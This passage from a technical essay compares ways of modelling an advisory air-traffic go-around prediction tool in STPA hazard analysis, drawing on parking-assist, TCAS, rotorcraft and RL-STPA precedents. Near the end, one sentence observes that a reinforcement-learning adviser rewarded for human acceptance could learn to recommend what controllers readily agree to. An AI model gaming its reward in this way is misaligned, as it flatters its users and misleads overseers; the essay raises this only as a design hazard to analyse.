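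A list of variables does not explain why someone would believe the wrong thing. Two extensions of STPA help with that. Megan France developed one with John Thomas, and France's 2017 thesis, *Engineering for humans*, says it aims to understand why unsafe behaviour may seem appropriate to the person at the time. France and Thomas (2017) applied it to pilots' control of pitch during stall recovery, using scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447.

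The workshop slides *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), which France and Thomas also worked on, set out the method. The analyst begins with an unsafe control action, such as a driver not braking when the parking computer fails to react to an obstacle. The analyst then identifies the relevant beliefs about the state of the process, its behaviour, and the environment. For example, the driver may think the parking system is on when it is off, expect it to brake automatically, or not realise that there is an obstacle.

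For each false belief, the analyst considers how it arose. The parking system may have switched itself off without the driver noticing, or the driver may have noticed but misunderstood the change. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016), which also extends STPA, similarly treats the availability of information and its detection separately. In the tower, a controller may be looking out of the window when the marker turns red, or may see it and mistake it for a conflict alert. Both lead to the false belief that the crew will land, but a more noticeable signal would help only in the first case.

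The method also covers people whose beliefs are correct. A driver who knows about the obstacle may still not brake, perhaps because they plan to switch the parking system off instead, or think the computer still has time to react. Similarly, an air traffic controller may believe a red marker but clear the departing aircraft anyway because they judge that it will be well out of the way before the arrival climbs, and a better warning would not correct that judgement.

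Green and colleagues also distinguish between a driver believing that there is a pedestrian in the way, that there is none, and that it is impossible to tell. The last belief may prompt a check. This distinction suits the yellow marker, which should leave the air traffic controller believing roughly that the tool has provided almost no information. The controller should then carry on with the usual checks. The mistake to look for is that a yellow marker leads a controller who knew the outcome was uncertain to expect a landing.

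The three groups of beliefs do not quite fit an advisory-only tool. The driver's beliefs about the parking computer count as beliefs about the process because the computer is part of what the driver supervises, but the go-around tool is not part of the traffic. Leveson and Thomas offer a better fit in an appendix to their handbook, which gives a human separate mental models of the controlled process, the automation, the environment and other STPA controllers. Beliefs about the tool's reliability and the meaning of its silence belong in the model of the automation. Stoll (2020), in *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft*, gives a practical example of such a list, with tables of a safety pilot's mental-model variables and then of the flaws in them that could lead to a particular unsafe control action.

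Harrington builds on France's work but pays more attention to how a person takes in information. In Harrington's model of a human controller, information processing comes before the mental model, because people cannot attend to everything they see and hear. The person's current goal replaces the operating mode that a computer would have. The same red marker may therefore affect an air traffic controller who is trying to clear a queue of departures differently from one who has little traffic.

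For each unsafe control action, Harrington uses four classes of scenario from Thomas's recent work. Two concern the information that an STPA controller receives. Suppose the air traffic controller clears an aircraft for take-off just before the next arrival goes around. In one class, the controller received correct input, here a red marker, but gave the clearance anyway. In the other, the input did not adequately indicate the situation, so the marker was yellow. The remaining classes cover a safe instruction that doesn't arrive as intended and a process that doesn't respond to it properly.

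Harrington then gives templates for explaining why the person acted that way. Several of them fit the go-around tool closely:

- **The person takes an input as a direct sign of the system's state when it measures something else.** The air traffic controller reads red as "is going around", but the classifier has found only that the approach resembles earlier ones that ended in a go-around.
- **The person disbelieves an input because the event is rare and nothing else supports it.** Go-arounds are rare, and the aircraft may still look steady on the radar screen.
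- **The person believes an input because it indicates what usually happens.** A yellow marker agrees with the expectation that the arrival will land.
- **The person's beliefs do not change because attention is on another source.** The marker turns red while the air traffic controller is checking the departing aircraft's flight strip.

Harrington suggests that alerts for rare events may need supporting data, so that people understand what triggered them. But the air traffic controllers in the SafeOPS interviews wanted little more than a change of colour. A short reason beside the marker, such as "too fast", might make a correct warning more credible, but it would take time to read. A classifier that combines many inputs may also not have one simple reason to display.

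Analysts need to be cautious when applying Harrington's templates to a tower. Harrington developed them mainly for managers and organisations, and tested them on the system that oversees over-the-counter laboratory tests in the United States. The templates leave out skill-based behaviour, meaning practised actions that need little conscious thought, because Harrington considers it unimportant for safety-critical decisions by managers and organisations. An experienced controller's scan of the runway and the screen probably includes a good deal of it. Leveson and Thomas recommend involving human factors experts when an analysis reaches this level of detail, and it would also help for the analyst to watch some controllers at work.

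### The oceanic in-trail procedure as a precedent

A published STPA of the in-trail procedure examines a case in which equipment informs a person who then acts. The procedure lets an aircraft over the ocean climb or descend through a flight level that another aircraft on the same track is using. Radar does not cover these areas, so air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft far apart and cannot grant many requests for a more economical level. Under the procedure, the crew uses information from onboard equipment to determine whether the distance and other criteria allow the manoeuvre, then asks air traffic control for approval. During the manoeuvre, the equipment provides information so that the crew can keep to a reduced separation.

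The 2013 paper by Fleming and colleagues has a table of unsafe control actions for the flight crew, covering two control actions: carrying out the procedure and breaking it off. The unsafe actions include carrying it out without approval, when the criteria are not satisfied, or with the wrong climb rate. If the equipment displayed a wrong distance, the analyst would record this as one of the reasons the crew believed the criteria were satisfied. *Safety Assurance in NextGen* (Fleming, Spencer and colleagues, 2012), the longer report on the same analysis, has tables of unsafe control actions for air traffic control and the flight crew, but none for the equipment.

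The longer report still specifies what the equipment should do, through design principles and a model of its behaviour, but it does so outside the tables of unsafe control actions. The 2013 paper also shows how requirements for an information source can be listed as constraints on its user. Of its nine constraints on the flight crew, eight state what the crew must or must not do, but the ninth is that the crew "shall be given positive notification" on reaching the requested level. The crew can't satisfy that constraint, because somebody else has to design the notification.

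Fleming and colleagues report that their analysis produced nineteen safety requirements missing from the official documents. One concerned the other aircraft, which the official analysis assumed would keep to its flight plan throughout the manoeuvre. The go-around example contains a similar assumption, that the next arrival will land. In both cases an STPA can uncover the assumption without treating the information equipment as an STPA controller.

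In the precedent, experienced STPA analysts, including the method's originator, left an information system without a table of unsafe control actions, but this does not show that the same choice is right for a go-around tool. The in-trail criteria, such as distance, concern the aircraft's positions when the crew checks them, so an error is a difference from a value that exists at that time. The equipment neither learns from past flights whether a manoeuvre is likely to succeed nor recommends one.

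### What both models leave out

Whether the analyst models the tool's output as feedback or as other information, the analysis has no table of unsafe control actions for the tool. The tool appears only as a possible reason for something the air traffic controller does or fails to do. If the analyst hasn't listed the clearance for a vehicle to cross the runway, for example, they are unlikely to consider how a false go-around warning might lead to it. The tool's internal logic is one step further back in the causal chain, so the analyst may not examine the threshold for a warning, the choice of training records or the rule that turns a prediction into words.

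Leveson and Thomas would probably regard this as a modest risk. They write that an analyst who mistakes a control action for feedback will usually find the same scenarios in the fourth step, when considering what happens if that feedback is missing or late. They also insist that scenarios include causes. An analyst who writes that a touchdown signal never arrived must explain why, for instance that a filter delayed the wheel-speed reading. An analyst who is equally thorough about the go-around tool will start with "the marker stayed yellow" and trace it back to the threshold and the training records.

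But the result then depends on how far the analyst traces the causes, and on whether anyone involved understands the classifier. An analyst may stop at "the tool gave a wrong prediction", which describes the problem but not its cause. Leveson and Thomas's list of sensor problems includes loss of power, inaccurate measurement, design errors and mistaken assumptions. For a classifier, the last two would have to cover most of what can go wrong.

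In their parking study, Green and colleagues compared four versions of the system. In the simplest, where the computer only steered, they found 42 unsafe control actions for the driver and five for the computer. In the most automated, they found 44 and 28. These totals depend on how finely the analysts divided the cases, so they do not measure risk. But even in the simplest version, a table for the driver alone would have left out the computer's five entries. Unlike the go-around tool, which moves nothing, the parking computer moves the car, so it clearly needs its own table.

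The omission matters more for the constructed variant than for the red marker. The variant has a rule that selects a response, and Leveson and Thomas associate control with purposeful decisions to achieve a goal. In an information model, "hold the departure" is only a message that may be right or wrong. An analyst who treats it that way may never consider whether the rule should also cover the instruction the arrival needs when the departing aircraft has already lined up.

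## Modelling the tool as a controller

An analyst who wants to include the tool's own decisions in the analysis can model the tool as an STPA controller whose control action is "recommend". For that action only, the air traffic controller is the process being controlled. In the third step of STPA, the analyst then lists separately for the tool when a recommendation, or the lack of one, would be unsafe. One objection is that the tool doesn't control the air traffic controller, who can ignore its recommendations.

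### Recommendations and obedience

Leveson and Thomas answer part of this objection by warning analysts not to confuse control with obedience. An STPA controller may issue a control action that nobody carries out, and the arrow for that action still belongs in the diagram. They add that designers may not always want obedience, since disregarding a command sometimes prevents a loss. Analysts draw an air traffic controller's instruction as a control action even though a flight crew can refuse it for safety reasons. The possibility of refusal therefore doesn't rule out drawing the tool's "hold the departure" as a control action too.

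Leveson and Thomas count some quite loose relationships as control. Managers control staff by assigning priorities, and airlines control crews by issuing standard operating procedures. "Hold the departure" is more specific than either, because it concerns one aircraft and one clearance.

Under the obedience rule, disobedience does not end a control relationship, but the mere possibility of compliance does not establish one. Instructions to pilots are generally binding, whereas the tool's design leaves air traffic controllers free to clear a departure despite its recommendation. The analyst therefore still needs a positive reason to call the tool an STPA controller.

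The same pages of the handbook also give reasons against modelling the tool as a controller. Leveson and Thomas write that the ability to trigger a response or influence behaviour is not the same as control. In their example, a signal indicating high temperature may cause an STPA controller to turn on a fan, but the signal is still feedback. By the same reasoning, a go-around tool could affect the decision about every departure without controlling anyone. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence by looking at goals, supervision and authority.

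### Goals, supervision and authority

According to Leveson and Thomas, control actions always serve a goal, but a component can provide feedback without being aware of one. Awareness is a poor test for software, since they treat an aircraft's brake computer as an STPA controller even though it is presumably no more aware of its purpose than a thermometer is. A more useful test is whether the program selects its output to produce an intended effect.

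The red marker appears whenever the estimate passes the threshold, even if no departure is waiting. The designers had a goal when they set the threshold, but the program does not choose between responses. The constructed variant shows "hold the departure" only when there is a departure to hold, and the message is meant to keep that aircraft on the ground. This goal is narrow, but so is the brake computer's. The computer brakes the aircraft after touchdown, and the crew decides when to land. The air traffic controller has the wider goal of keeping all the traffic apart and moving, and may have to give up the hold to meet it.

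Supervision typically means monitoring the entities below, having better information or ability to judge what they do, and guiding them or intervening. The red-marker tool receives no information about the air traffic controller. The variant reads the flight strips, so it monitors part of the air traffic controller's work. It may be better at recognising that an approach resembles earlier ones that ended in a go-around. But it receives no view of the runway, no radio calls from the crew, and no data on what a neighbouring sector has agreed to. It therefore lacks much of the information needed to judge whether a clearance is sensible, and it cannot intervene if the air traffic controller gives one that is not.

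Neither tool has any authority. The air traffic controller can clear the departure without giving a reason. This could change even if the software stayed the same, for instance if management required a written explanation for every rejected recommendation. The recommendation would then be closer to an instruction, backed by the authority management already has over air traffic controllers.

The analyst should therefore find out who is responsible for the rule that turns a prediction into "hold the departure". *System Safety for Health Information Technology*, a 2025 report from MIT, applies STPA to health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including tools that advise clinicians. One of the seven factors it links to recurring weaknesses is a lack of ownership of clinical rules. A tower could have the same problem if the developers wrote the rule, management approved it, and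 neither expected to have to revise it.

By these criteria, the variant that produces the red marker is not an STPA controller. It has its own goal and some features of supervision, but no authority. Drawing it as a controller is therefore a modelling device rather than a description of who is in charge. Leveson and Thomas leave room for this, since they think mistakes about who controls whom seldom affect the results much. The device's value depends on what the analyst writes down as a result of using it.

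### What the analyst has to specify

The table below treats the constructed variant as an STPA controller and works from its responsibilities to the feedback it needs.

| Responsibility | What the process model must contain | Feedback that could supply it | What the variant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a hold when the next arrival is likely to go around | How likely a go-around is, and whether a departure is waiting | Surveillance data, weather reports, flight strips | All three |
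| Recommend a hold only when holding is safer than clearing | Whether the departure is on the runway, and how far away the arrival is | Ground radar, surveillance data | The arrival's distance and the departure's line-up clearance, but not its position on the ground |
| Withdraw the recommendation when it no longer applies | Whether the departure has take-off clearance, and whether the arrival has landed or gone around | Flight strips, surveillance data | Both, though a strip entry may lag behind the spoken clearance |
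| Respond suitably to agreement or refusal | Whether the air traffic controller has accepted, refused or not seen the recommendation | An acknowledgement | No direct feedback |
| Show when it cannot advise | Whether its inputs are complete and current | Time stamps, self-checks | Nothing specified |

The control algorithm is the rule that determines when the tool shows "hold the departure". Comparing it with the second responsibility in the table reveals that the rule fails to use the arrival's distance or the departure's line-up clearance to assess whether holding is safer, even though the tool receives both. The tool shows the same words for an aircraft beside the runway and for one already lined up, although holding the second one blocks the runway. An analyst who treated the tool as a source of information might also notice this, but would have no table row to prompt the comparison.

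Filling in the feedback column means asking how the tool detects that the air traffic controller has rejected its recommendation. Suppose the air traffic controller disagrees with the advice to hold a departure, clears the aircraft for take-off by radio and updates the strip a few seconds later. Until the strip is updated, "hold the departure" remains beside the call sign of an aircraft that is starting its take-off. An air traffic controller who glanced back at the screen might mistake the message for a new warning and tell the crew to stop, which might be safe at low speed but dangerous at high speed. To prevent this, the designers could give the tool a faster signal that the clearance has been given, or make the message expire.

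In this design, the tool can detect a refusal only from the strip, which does not show the reason. Agreement is even harder to detect. If the strip still shows no take-off clearance after ten seconds, the air traffic controller may have accepted the advice, may not have seen it, or may be holding the aircraft because of wake turbulence from an earlier departure. An "acknowledge" button would help, but it would add a task at a busy moment, and pressing it would not prove that the controller had considered the advice.

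The designers also have to decide what the tool should do when someone refuses a recommendation. It could repeat the recommendation, make it more prominent or drop it. Repeating it may help someone who missed it, but puts pressure on someone who had a good reason to reject it. This question does not arise for the red-marker tool because it makes no recommendations.

### Above, beside or below the air traffic controller

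An analyst who treats "recommend" as a control action must, strictly speaking, place the tool above the air traffic controller in the diagram, because a higher position represents greater authority.

Placing the tool above the air traffic controller in the diagram implies that it has authority over the controller, which is false for both versions as designed. A reader might conclude that refusing a recommendation needs special justification. However, the placement could be accurate for a tower where the procedures discourage refusal or where people have stopped questioning the tool. An analyst could draw this arrangement in a second diagram, as a condition that the operator should prevent.

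If the tool is below the air traffic controller in the control structure, the air traffic controller supervises it, as a flight crew supervises the brake computer, and the recommendation travels upwards as feedback. The tool can still be an STPA controller in this position, as the brake computer is, but unlike the brake computer, which has the brakes beneath it, the go-around tool has nothing beneath it. The downward arrow from the air traffic controller needs a label, such as "switch off" or "set the threshold", but the constructed variant accepts no such command. The analyst might therefore discover that the air traffic controller is supposed to supervise the tool but cannot control it. If only the tower supervisor can switch the tool off, the arrow should start from the supervisor.

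Placing the tool beside the air traffic controller in the diagram represents authority most accurately, because neither has authority over the other. But Leveson and Thomas reserve horizontal arrows for communication outside a control relationship, so an analyst going through the control actions would skip the tool's recommendation. The analyst should therefore note on the diagram that the recommendation's arrow needs its own rows even though it carries no authority.

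The side-by-side layout could also suggest that the tool and the air traffic controller both direct the aircraft. Leveson and Thomas warn that when two STPA controllers share a process, each may make assumptions about what the other is doing, and responsibility may become diffuse. The tool has no arrow to the aircraft, so it cannot issue a conflicting instruction. But an air traffic controller might watch the arrival less closely, assuming that the tool is monitoring it.

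In any of these positions, the tool needs somebody above it who can change it. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) consider systems that alter their own behaviour while running. They draw the part that makes the changes as an STPA controller above the part it changes. SafeOPS did not propose a tool that adapts itself, but the same arrangement works for developers who retrain a classifier or move its threshold. Their control action is to install the new version, and their feedback includes the classifier's record of correct and false warnings.

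Diemert and Weber also classify changes by when engineers can show that they are safe. If a go-around tool switched between two thresholds according to the weather, engineers could test both in advance, but the tool would have to confirm the weather before each switch. If it retrained itself every night on the day's approaches, nobody could test every possible new version beforehand, so its safety would have to be assessed while it was in service.

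### How three earlier analyses modelled advice

The clearest precedent for giving an adviser its own rows is the analysis of TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system carried on aircraft, in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004). TCAS shows the pilot where nearby aircraft are and gives escape manoeuvres, such as "descend" or "don't descend", known as resolution advisories. Leveson calls the resolution advisories the control actions of TCAS but does not apply that term to the traffic information. By the same distinction, "hold the departure" from the go-around tools would be a control action, and the red marker would be information.

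Leveson applies all four types of unsafe control action to TCAS advisories. TCAS may fail to provide an advisory that would avoid a near collision, provide one that reduces vertical separation, provide one too late, or remove one too soon. A separate list covers the pilot's actions, such as starting the right manoeuvre but stopping before the danger has passed. The analyst can therefore assess the advisory and the manoeuvre separately, and record an unsafe manoeuvre that follows a correct advisory. The process model for TCAS includes the state of the pilot's displays and controls as well as the positions of the aircraft.

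The analogy between TCAS and the go-around tool is weaker on authority. In Leveson's account, the pilot is responsible for carrying out the escape manoeuvre, whereas the air traffic controller has no such responsibility to carry out "hold the departure". The word "advisory" does not distinguish the two cases, because Leveson also uses it for the instructions that air traffic controllers give pilots. The same report has separate diagrams for automation that issues commands directly and automation that only assists human decisions. The TCAS analysis is good evidence that an STPA controller can act entirely through a person, but it provides less support for treating an optional recommendation in the same way.

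*A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft* (Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues, 2016) gives even simple alerts their own rows. It analyses the system that shows warnings, cautions and advisories to the crew of the UH-60MU, a version of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter. The analysis concentrates on the electrical and flight control systems because the helicopter has more than 200 such messages. In the paper's model, the interface between the crew and the helicopter has responsibilities, including turning sensor data into alerts, and it has a process model of the equipment, "as is true for all controllers".

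One row of their table treats switching on an electrical caution as a control action of the crew-alerting display. The display may fail to show the caution when it should, show it when the conditions for it do not exist, or show it too late for the crew to recover. They entered "N/A" for a caution that stops too soon or lasts too long. But the interface is below the flight crew in the control structure, and the text describes warning lights as feedback to the crew. Missing cautions also appear in the fourth step, among the reasons a crew on battery power might not switch off equipment in time. The crew may not receive the caution, or other alerts may mask it.

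Abrecht and colleagues model a caution as both a control action and feedback. This departs from the diagram's conventions, but it lets the table cover whether the display gives the right caution at the right time, and the scenarios cover whether the crew notices and uses it. The red marker is an alert of the same kind, so on this precedent it could have its own rows in the table even though it fails the tests for an STPA controller. Leveson co-wrote both this study and the in-trail analysis by Fleming and colleagues, which had no such rows for the cockpit equipment, so even experienced analysts have not followed one fixed rule.

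The third precedent looks closest to the go-around variant because the advice goes to air traffic controllers. In ground-based interval management, a tool calculates speeds that would space aircraft properly, and air traffic controllers may pass them on to the crews. MIT's Systems Engineering Research Lab carried out an STPA of the concept in 2013. Harkleroad, Vela and Kuchar (2013) assessed the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Method and Results to Support NextGen*. They report 43 unsafe control actions and nine high-level safety constraints but do not reproduce the control structure, so the total does not show whether any of the 43 belong to the tool.

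The quoted requirements mostly concern the air traffic controller who receives the advice. Controllers must put an immediate conflict ahead of spacing goals further along the route, and must take appropriate action if the advice is unsafe. The analysis assigns the second requirement to air traffic control and official procedures. This fits a model in which the air traffic controller issues the speed change and the tool's error is one of the causes, but it does not rule out separate rows for the tool.

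The same analysis found a problem in the tool's own process model. The automation might not receive changes to flight plans, or information that an air traffic controller had turned an aircraft off its route. It could then calculate advice for a path the aircraft was no longer following. The analysis proposed giving the automation this information, or training air traffic controllers to recognise and reject unsuitable advice. Harkleroad and colleagues prefer the design change because training does not enforce safe behaviour. For the go-around variant, this would mean providing a faster link to the clearances before adding any training about outdated messages.

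Harkleroad and colleagues also describe two false beliefs that an air traffic controller might form. One is that the automation has checked its speed advice for conflicts, and the other is that no advice means no speed change is needed. With the go-around variant, an air traffic controller might similarly assume that "hold the departure" takes the blocked runway into account, or that an empty display means the departure is safe to clear. To prevent the first mistake, the designers must state which hazards the recommendation covers, ideally in the table of responsibilities.

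### When part of the STPA controller is learned

The variant's control algorithm is a rule that anyone can read, so an analyst can compare it with the responsibilities and see what it leaves out. This is much harder when the decision comes from a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large number of learned values. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. In this training, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually develops a policy (a mapping from observations to actions) that earns more reward.

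The go-around variant is only partly of this kind. Its learned classifier supplies only one item in the process model, the likelihood of a go-around, and its control algorithm is not learned. In the systems that Senczyszyn and colleagues have in mind, training combines the process model and the control algorithm, so an analyst cannot inspect them separately. A go-around tool would be closer to those systems if its developers trained it directly on air traffic controllers' past decisions to hold or clear departures. It could then reproduce the controllers' habits without any record of their reasons.

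RL-STPA keeps the first step of STPA but divides the mission into phases instead of modelling a control structure. Engineers train the policy on the whole mission and then test it on each phase. They still use the four types of unsafe control action, although Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest that "unsafe agent actions" might be a better name. To find loss scenarios, the engineers vary conditions such as sensor noise, delay and wind and observe when the behaviour becomes unsafe. They use the results to limit where the system may operate and to change the reward or the training programme, then repeat the analysis on the retrained system.

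Senczyszyn and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated drone delivering a package through a forest. They divided the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. The drone succeeded in every run with no wind or a light breeze. Its success rate was 95 per cent in wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. They concluded that it was safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, provided that the obstacles did not vary in size.

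That conclusion overstates the results. In the windless test, the drone flew past a single tree 20 times without a collision, but it broke the minimum separation of 0.25 metres, which the study lists as a hazard. Even 20 successes in 20 runs are statistically compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14 per cent. The study also gives no results for the retrained drone, so it does not show that the cycle of analysis and retraining works.

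The table of unsafe control actions lists "obstacle avoidance" as a single control action, although it is a responsibility that the drone meets through many small commands. The table also puts avoidance that is too weak under "stopped too soon, applied too long", whereas Leveson and Thomas treat an insufficient command as a case of providing an unsafe one. The go-around variant is easier to analyse because "hold the departure" is one identifiable output.

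Several parts of RL-STPA would still suit an advisory tool that learned from records. Engineers could divide the go-around tool's task by the arrival's distance and by whether the departure is waiting beside the runway, lined up or already cleared. They could then disturb the inputs in each situation, for example by shifting the broadcast altitude, withholding a weather report or delaying a strip entry. If a small altitude error turns many markers red at two miles but few at eight, the tool needs a check on its data when the arrival is close.

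Operating limits transfer too. A classifier trained mainly on one runway direction might perform badly on the other, so the developers could disable the recommendation for that direction until they had tested it. But such limits are hard to establish for rare events. Dividing the 1,883 go-arounds in the SafeOPS records among ten wind bands would leave fewer than 200 in each on average, and probably far fewer in the strongest winds.

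An analysis of an advisory-only tool cannot replace the control structure the way Senczyszyn and colleagues do. They can score a run by whether the drone hits a tree, because the learned policy moves the drone. Disturbing the inputs of a go-around classifier shows only how its warnings change. Whether a changed warning leads to a hazard depends on the air traffic controller, so the analyst still needs the control structure diagram to link the warning to the hazard, and simulator sessions to find out how people respond.

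Changing the reward does not apply either, since a classifier trained on labelled records has none. Its developers can instead add records, correct labels or move the threshold. If they trained a later version by reinforcement learning, the analyst would also have to examine the reward. For example, rewarding the tool each time an air traffic controller accepted its advice could teach it to recommend what people readily agree to, including holds they had already decided on.

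## Choosing a representation: one example modelled three ways

The feedback, information and controller models are easiest to compare when the tool and the traffic stay the same. Suppose a tower's go-around tool has both displays described so far, the marker that turns red and the message "hold the departure". Aircraft A is on final approach, and aircraft B is waiting to depart from the same runway. A is going to break off its landing, but the tool misses this, so the marker stays yellow and no message appears beside B's call sign.

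For most go-arounds, the air traffic controller would get no warning before clearing B for take-off. *Integrated risk framework* (Abate and Humm, 2022) explains that SafeOPS aimed for about 90 per cent of its warnings to be right and accepted that it would predict only about 20 per cent of go-arounds. Beller and colleagues report similar results for Munich, where the classifier predicted 8 per cent of go-arounds at six nautical miles from the runway, 21 per cent at four and 34 per cent at two. In their simulation, the departing aircraft was cleared for take-off when the arrival was 2.7 miles out, so a warning at two miles came too late to prevent the clearance. Even if the warnings at six and four miles never concerned the same aircraft, they would cover only 29 per cent of go-arounds, leaving at least 71 per cent without a warning in time.

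In the simulation without a prediction, the arrival broke off its landing 0.9 miles from the runway, shortly after the departure had lifted off. The two aircraft came within 1.93 nautical miles of each other while less than 300 metres apart in height, losing minimum separation. When the researchers displayed a correct prediction at four miles, the controllers kept the departure on the runway and sent the arrival around, and the aircraft stayed more than 1,000 metres apart vertically. Beller and colleagues did not simulate a missed prediction because they assumed it would turn out much like a go-around without the tool.

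All three models include the same unsafe control action, in which the air traffic controller clears B for take-off when A is about to go around. They differ in how the analyst traces that action to the tool.

### The same miss in three diagrams

In the feedback model, the tool appears only as an upward arrow labelled "go-around prediction". The advice "hold the departure" fits badly because it concerns B but depends mainly on data from A, and neither aircraft is its source. An analyst would probably merge it with the prediction or leave it out. The missed prediction appears in the fourth step of STPA, as feedback that did not show what A was about to do.

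In the information model, the tool has its own box, with arrows from its data sources. The miss still appears only in the fourth step, but the analyst can now see what the tool receives and therefore what it lacks. For example, if A's crew breaks off the landing because a cockpit light suggests that the landing gear is not locked, none of the arrows carries that information to the tool.

When the tool is modelled as an STPA controller, the miss has its own row in the table produced in the third step: the tool does not recommend holding B when A is about to go around and B has no take-off clearance. The row stays even though the air traffic controller might hold B anyway, because STPA is a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas invert each unsafe control action to get a constraint, which here is that the tool must recommend holding B whenever A is about to go around.

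The SafeOPS classifier falls far short of that constraint, so the team has a conflict to resolve before it examines any causes. The team can lower the threshold and accept more needless holds, or it can limit the tool's responsibility to certain go-arounds and state that the air traffic controller must manage the rest without help.

| | Feedback | Other information | STPA controller |
|---|---|---|---|
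| Elements drawn | An upward arrow from A, with no box for the tool | A box for the tool, its data sources and a sideways arrow to the air traffic controller | A box with responsibilities, a process model, a rule for recommending and feedback, with the developers above it |
| Where the miss first appears | Fourth step, as a cause of B's clearance | Fourth step, as a cause of B's clearance | Third step, as an unsafe control action of the tool |
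| Questions prompted | Did A's data arrive? Was the program running? How old was the result? What did the air traffic controller take yellow to mean? | The same questions, and also: Could any of the tool's inputs have revealed this go-around? What other information did the air traffic controller have? | Which go-arounds is the tool responsible for? Who set the threshold, and why? What did the tool's data show about A and B? How do the developers find out about a miss? |
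| Requirements produced | The display must distinguish "no warning" from "not working". A result must expire after a set time. | The makers must list the causes of go-arounds that the tool cannot detect. The air traffic controller must make the usual checks whatever the marker's colour. | The developers must justify the share of go-arounds that the tool catches before B's clearance. They must review every miss. |
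| Main recipients | Display designers | Makers, tower managers and trainers | Developers of the classifier and the rule |

The columns show what each diagram makes easy to notice. An experienced analyst could write any of these requirements from any of the three models, so we compare what a competent but busy team would probably find with each.

### Testing the handbook's claim

Leveson and Thomas expect an analyst who mislabels a control action as feedback to find the same scenarios anyway, when considering missing and late feedback in the fourth step. The example can be used to test this expectation.

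In the go-around example, the three models lead to similar findings about missing and late outputs. If the program has stopped, an analyst using any of them will ask what the air traffic controller sees and whether it looks like a normal approach. If the prediction arrives only when A is two miles out, it is late feedback in one model and a late recommendation in another. Either way, the analyst can derive the same requirement that the result must reach the tower before B normally gets its clearance. All three models also give the analyst reason to doubt that a missed prediction is like having no tool, since a controller who sees a yellow marker may watch A less closely.

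The claim can be extended beyond the handbook's example. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) applies the four types of unsafe control action to feedback as well. The analyst considers feedback that is missing, arrives when it should not, arrives early or late, or stops too soon or continues too long. This should also lead the analyst to notice false warnings and messages that stay on the screen after they no longer apply.

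But Leveson and Thomas search for causes by working backwards from the unsafe control actions already in the table. For example, an outdated "hold the departure" might lead the air traffic controller to stop B during its take-off. If the tool is modelled as an STPA controller, the analyst finds this case through the row for a recommendation that lasts too long. If it is modelled as a channel for information, the analyst finds the case only if the air traffic controller's control actions already include "stop the take-off", which a team that had concentrated on clearances could easily have left out.

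The analyst also has fewer questions to ask about a channel than about an STPA controller. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists what to examine when an STPA controller acts unsafely despite correct input: its responsibilities, how it decides, its beliefs, how it interprets inputs, its operating mode and any other inputs it had. For a source of feedback, the analyst asks only why it did not adequately indicate the true situation.

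Suppose the classifier estimated a 40 per cent chance that A would go around, but the marker stayed yellow because somebody had set the threshold higher to keep false alarms rare. The data were complete, the program worked as designed, and the result arrived on time, so an analyst looking for faults in a channel would find none.

An analyst who examines how the tool decides will soon reach that choice and can then ask whether one threshold suits every situation. A needless hold wastes a gap if B is still beside the runway, but forces A to go around if B has already lined up. An estimate of 40 per cent might therefore justify a hold in one case but not the other.

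The choice of model also affects who has to act on the results. Each unsafe control action has a source, and inverting the action gives a constraint on that source. If the tool has no rows in the table of unsafe control actions, the third step produces constraints only on people, such as that the air traffic controller must not clear B when A is about to go around. No air traffic controller can reliably obey that constraint, because nobody in the tower knows what A will do. The analyst can still write requirements for the tool later, since Thomas includes rules for feedback among the possible solutions, but when the tool is only an arrow in the model, it is not obvious who is responsible for meeting them.

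The best reply to these objections is that a careful analyst can refine the channel later. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with an abstract diagram and adding detail, and Thomas shows how much an analyst can learn from even a simple sensor. He uses the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose computer shut down the descent engines while it was still above the surface, because sensors in its legs had signalled a touchdown. Thomas has the analyst assume that the sensors worked as specified and then work out what input would have produced that signal. The input was vibration above a set level, which the legs caused as they unfolded. In the same way, an analyst who started with a plain arrow could still trace a yellow marker back to an estimate below the threshold.

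This is a good answer, but it depends on the analyst continuing the search. In Thomas's 2024 procedure, the team first looks for solutions to broad scenarios, then refines the scenarios for which it has found none. The team might accept "Train air traffic controllers not to rely on a yellow marker" as a solution and never examine the classifier. An analyst who continues and asks what the tool is responsible for and how it should behave when B is on the runway is already treating it as an STPA controller, even though the diagram keeps the old label.

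Thomas also reports that in eight years of trials, this more formal search always found scenarios that analysts had overlooked. Thomas developed the procedure, so the report is not independent evidence. If it is right, it weakens the handbook's claim, which relies on the fourth step to catch whatever the third has missed. The claim is most convincing for outputs that are missing or late because of a fault, and least convincing for outputs that the tool withheld or selected by design.

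No published study seems to have tested this by modelling one system in several ways and comparing the results. *A Systems-Theoretic Framework for Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures* (Poh, 2025) uses STPA scenarios to compare options for managing urban air traffic, but the options are different designs. The four parking systems that Green and colleagues analysed also differed in what the computer did. *Modelling Multiple Levels of Abstraction in Hierarchical Control Structures* (Rejzek, Björnsdóttir and Krauss, 2017) addresses the related problem of how to draw a control structure at several levels of detail. The comparison of the three go-around models therefore rests on reasoning and a single example. A proper test would give separate teams the same description of a tool, assign each team a different way to draw it, and compare the requirements they produced.

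### A rule for choosing

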